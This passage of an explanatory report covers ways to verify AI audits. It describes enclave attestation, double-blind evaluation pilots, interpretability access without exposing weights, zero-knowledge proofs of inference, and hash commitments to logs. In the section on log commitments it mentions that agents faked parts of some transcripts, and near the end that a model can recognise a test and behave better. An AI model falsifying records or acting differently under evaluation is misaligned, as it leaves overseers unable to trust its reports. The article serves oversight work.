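2. When the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software as it loads.
3. The overseer sends the enclave a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the random number.
5. The overseer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the hashes match the agreed software, and that the random number is the new one, which rules out an old report.
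6. If everything matches, the overseer sends its test questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. The overseer needs the source code to find that out, and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it, so that the hashes match. An overseer without the skills to do this can ask any expert it trusts.

The weights need a similar check, because an enclave could run the agreed software with the wrong model loaded. If the developer also hashes the weights, the servers that answer customers can report the same hash as the enclave that ran the audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of audit results so that users can check whether the model they are using was audited.

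### The first trial with real secrets

In 2024 Anthropic and UK AISI tried out an enclave with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side put anything sensitive at risk. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google went further in August 2026. AVERI, the audit institute led by Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

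OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for the trial, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, which makes it hard to agree on what the enclave should run. OpenMined's software lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve. Each side can then be fairly confident that the other's hidden code won't leak its secrets.

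Google's trial fell short of this design. AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list, because Gemini relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace. Outsiders also couldn't exactly rebuild part of the operating system. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and AVERI's protection from Google depended partly on attestation reports that Google itself signed and verified.

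The trial was an advance on the one with GPT-2, but it used a model small enough to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues describe how the test worked but don't report how Gemini scored. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

### A glass box for the model's internals

The Google trial let evaluators send prompts and read replies. Evaluators who want to study a model's internals need more access, which puts the developer at greater risk. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) addresses this problem with a design it calls a "de facto glass-box".

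The design has three parts. An enclave holds the model. An instrument interface lets evaluators measure what happens inside the model without seeing the raw weights. A release system controls what leaves the enclave to limit how much an evaluator could extract.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested. The evaluator sends a small classifier and 3,000 prompts, each 500 word fragments long, into the enclave. If one layer of the model produces 8,000 numbers per fragment, at two bytes each, the internal signals come to 24 gigabytes. The classifier can read them inside the enclave and send out 3,000 scores, about 12 kilobytes, so the evaluator gets an answer without taking the signals away.

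Limiting how much data an evaluator can take out protects the model's weights well. A model with 744 billion parameters takes up at least 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so an evaluator limited to 100 megabytes could take out at most about 0.013% of it. The limit does little to protect smaller secrets, such as the number of layers, which fits in two digits, so someone also has to read the data before it is released. If the developer does this, it can delay or remove awkward results, as it can when it reviews a written report.

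The proposal describes the confidential computing as ready for use, but the instrument interface still needs building and testing. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that proposed an architecture of this kind, has tried some of the parts. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia chips and read its internal signals with an open-source tool from UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform. The trial measured speed and feasibility. It did not test whether the controls would stop an evaluator from stealing a secret, because anyone can download GLM-5.1.

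With the tool attached, protection slowed the model by about a third. Most of the slowdown occurred because the tool makes the main processor send instructions to the AI chips one at a time, and encryption delays each exchange. A better-designed tool could avoid much of it.

Estimates of how much confidential computing slows chips down vary widely. Phala, a company that offers confidential computing, reports larger slowdowns on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. It says the relative slowdown is growing because the chips have sped up much more than the encrypted path into them.

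| Source | Model and hardware | Use | Loss of speed from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one H100 | 64 requests at once | 3% |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one H100 | One request at a time | 15% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, eight H200s | Ordinary replies | 7% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, eight H200s | Reading internal signals | 33% |
| Phala | Dense models (which use all their weights for each word), B300 | Writing replies | 13–22% |
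| Phala | Mixture-of-experts models (which use only some), B300 | Serving users | Up to 25% |

Even a one-third loss of speed is acceptable for an audit that lasts a few weeks. The loss matters much more if an overseer wants every server that answers customers to run in an enclave, because a developer that lost 25% of its speed would need a third more chips to serve the same number of people.

Some developers would also have to change hardware to use confidential computing. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, didn't yet support it in October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. If a developer moves a model to different chips for an audit, the overseer needs some evidence that the model behaves the same way on them.

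*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use. OpenMined and Pour Demain have proposed a European pilot. They put it on the programme of a Brussels event on 16 November that had two AI Office specialists on its panel, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026).

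### Proving where an answer came from

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, without special hardware and without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, such as a hash of its weights. It can't change the weights later without changing the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produced it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) explains that a user can check the proof with only the public commitment.

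Most of a language model's computing time goes to multiplying large grids of numbers, so the proof needs a shortcut for checking multiplication. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, and the weights form a grid with the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The correct outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into a single number by adding ten times the second entry to the first. The rows become 41 and 25, and the outputs become 157. Since 2 × 41 + 3 × 25 is also 157, the outputs pass. False outputs of 17 and 15 would become 167 and fail.

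A developer that knew the random number in advance could cheat, because outputs of 7 and 15 also give 157. The checker must pick the number after the developer has committed to its outputs, and from a range so large that a lucky guess is practically impossible. Wang's system uses this kind of check and adds cryptography to hide the weights. For two grids of 1,000 by 1,000, it cuts the number of steps that need proving from about a billion to about two million.

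Proofs still take the developer a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, a test of 3,000 prompts would take about 13 days on the same machine, even if each prompt needed only one proof.

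Wang designed a system for a model almost a hundred times larger, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. As the model grows, the proof stays the same size and takes the overseer no longer to check, but the developer has to do more work to produce it. Wang also had to convert the weights to whole numbers, so a proof covers the converted model. An overseer would want evidence that this model gives the same answers as the original.

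*NanoZK* (2026) reduces the wait by proving each layer of a model separately and linking the layers with hashes, so many machines can work at once. If a model had 80 layers and each took five minutes to prove, 80 machines could finish in about five minutes, while one machine would need nearly seven hours. The total amount of computing would be the same.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a different method, in which the developer commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation and then reveals only a random sample. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and each check about 12. But a sample can miss a false step. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, so a developer would probably want to limit the number of checks.

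Proofs could also confirm that a developer trained a model the way it described. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its researchers timed each type of operation separately, on artificial data, and added up the results, so they haven't shown that anyone can prove a complete training run at that size. The developer could commit to the finished weights once and reuse that commitment in later audits.

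### Commitments to logs

Commitments take much less computation for logs, because nobody has to prove a calculation. At the end of each day, a developer could hash every transcript, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash is left, which it would send to the overseer. If the developer later edited or deleted a transcript, the logs would no longer produce the hash the overseer holds. If a day had 10,000 transcripts, the developer could prove that one of them was included by showing only that transcript and 14 hashes, so the other transcripts could stay private.

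If OpenAI had done this in July 2026, METR could have checked that the transcripts it received were the ones OpenAI had stored at the time, but not whether they were true. Agents had faked parts of some transcripts, and a hash only shows whether an entry was changed after it was hashed. A commitment also can't show that the log was complete to begin with, because the hash doesn't cover events that nobody recorded.

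An overseer needs a second record to find entries missing from the developer's records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that copy network traffic as it passes. The developer commits to its records first, and the overseer then picks a random sample to check.

Suppose the log leaves out 1% of the events that crossed the network. If the overseer draws 300 events from the network record and looks for each one in the log, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Drawing entries from the log and looking for them in the network record would never reveal a gap, because the omitted events aren't in the log to be drawn. The network record will also miss events if the developer has a connection that the overseer doesn't know about, or if an agent never uses the network.

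Enclaves could also make it easier for developers to share logs that contain customers' conversations. *Auditor in a box* describes an open AI model that runs inside an enclave and processes private data using commands both parties have agreed on. An overseer could use it to search every conversation for, say, attempts to build a weapon, without a person reading any of them. That would answer much of the privacy objection, but the AI model could search only the files the developer supplied.

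### The new intermediaries

Confidential computing reduces an overseer's dependence on the developer but makes it depend on other companies.

| Intermediary | What could go wrong | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Someone steals the keys that vouch for its chips | Repeat the test on another maker's chips |
| Cloud host | It switches the enclave off or works with the chip maker to break in | Use a host with no stake in the developer |
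| Attestation service | It approves a false report | The overseer checks the signatures itself |
| Software author | A flaw lets data out or lets someone alter the results | Publish the code and let outsiders rebuild it |

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud host and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. This is reassuring when both are independent of the developer, but less so when the developer is also the host, as in Google's trial. An attacker who finds a flaw in the technology also needs no help from either company. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence.

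An overseer who uses zero-knowledge proofs has to trust whoever wrote the proof software, but doesn't have to depend on a chip maker or cloud host. Statistical tests depend on whoever supplies the reference.

These methods also can't make a developer cooperate. In OpenMined's system, the developer can refuse to approve a test, and whoever launched the enclave can turn it off. A developer can provide perfect attestation for one model and not disclose its other models. Attestation doesn't stop a model from recognising a test and behaving better than usual.

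A regulator with legal powers could solve some of these problems. The European Commission, which can already order access to weights and servers, could ask a developer to list every model in use, commit to a hash of each one's weights, and run the audit on a cloud that belongs to neither the developer nor its investors. The Commission could then compare the hashes from the audit with hashes taken from servers it picked at random, on a day the developer didn't choose.
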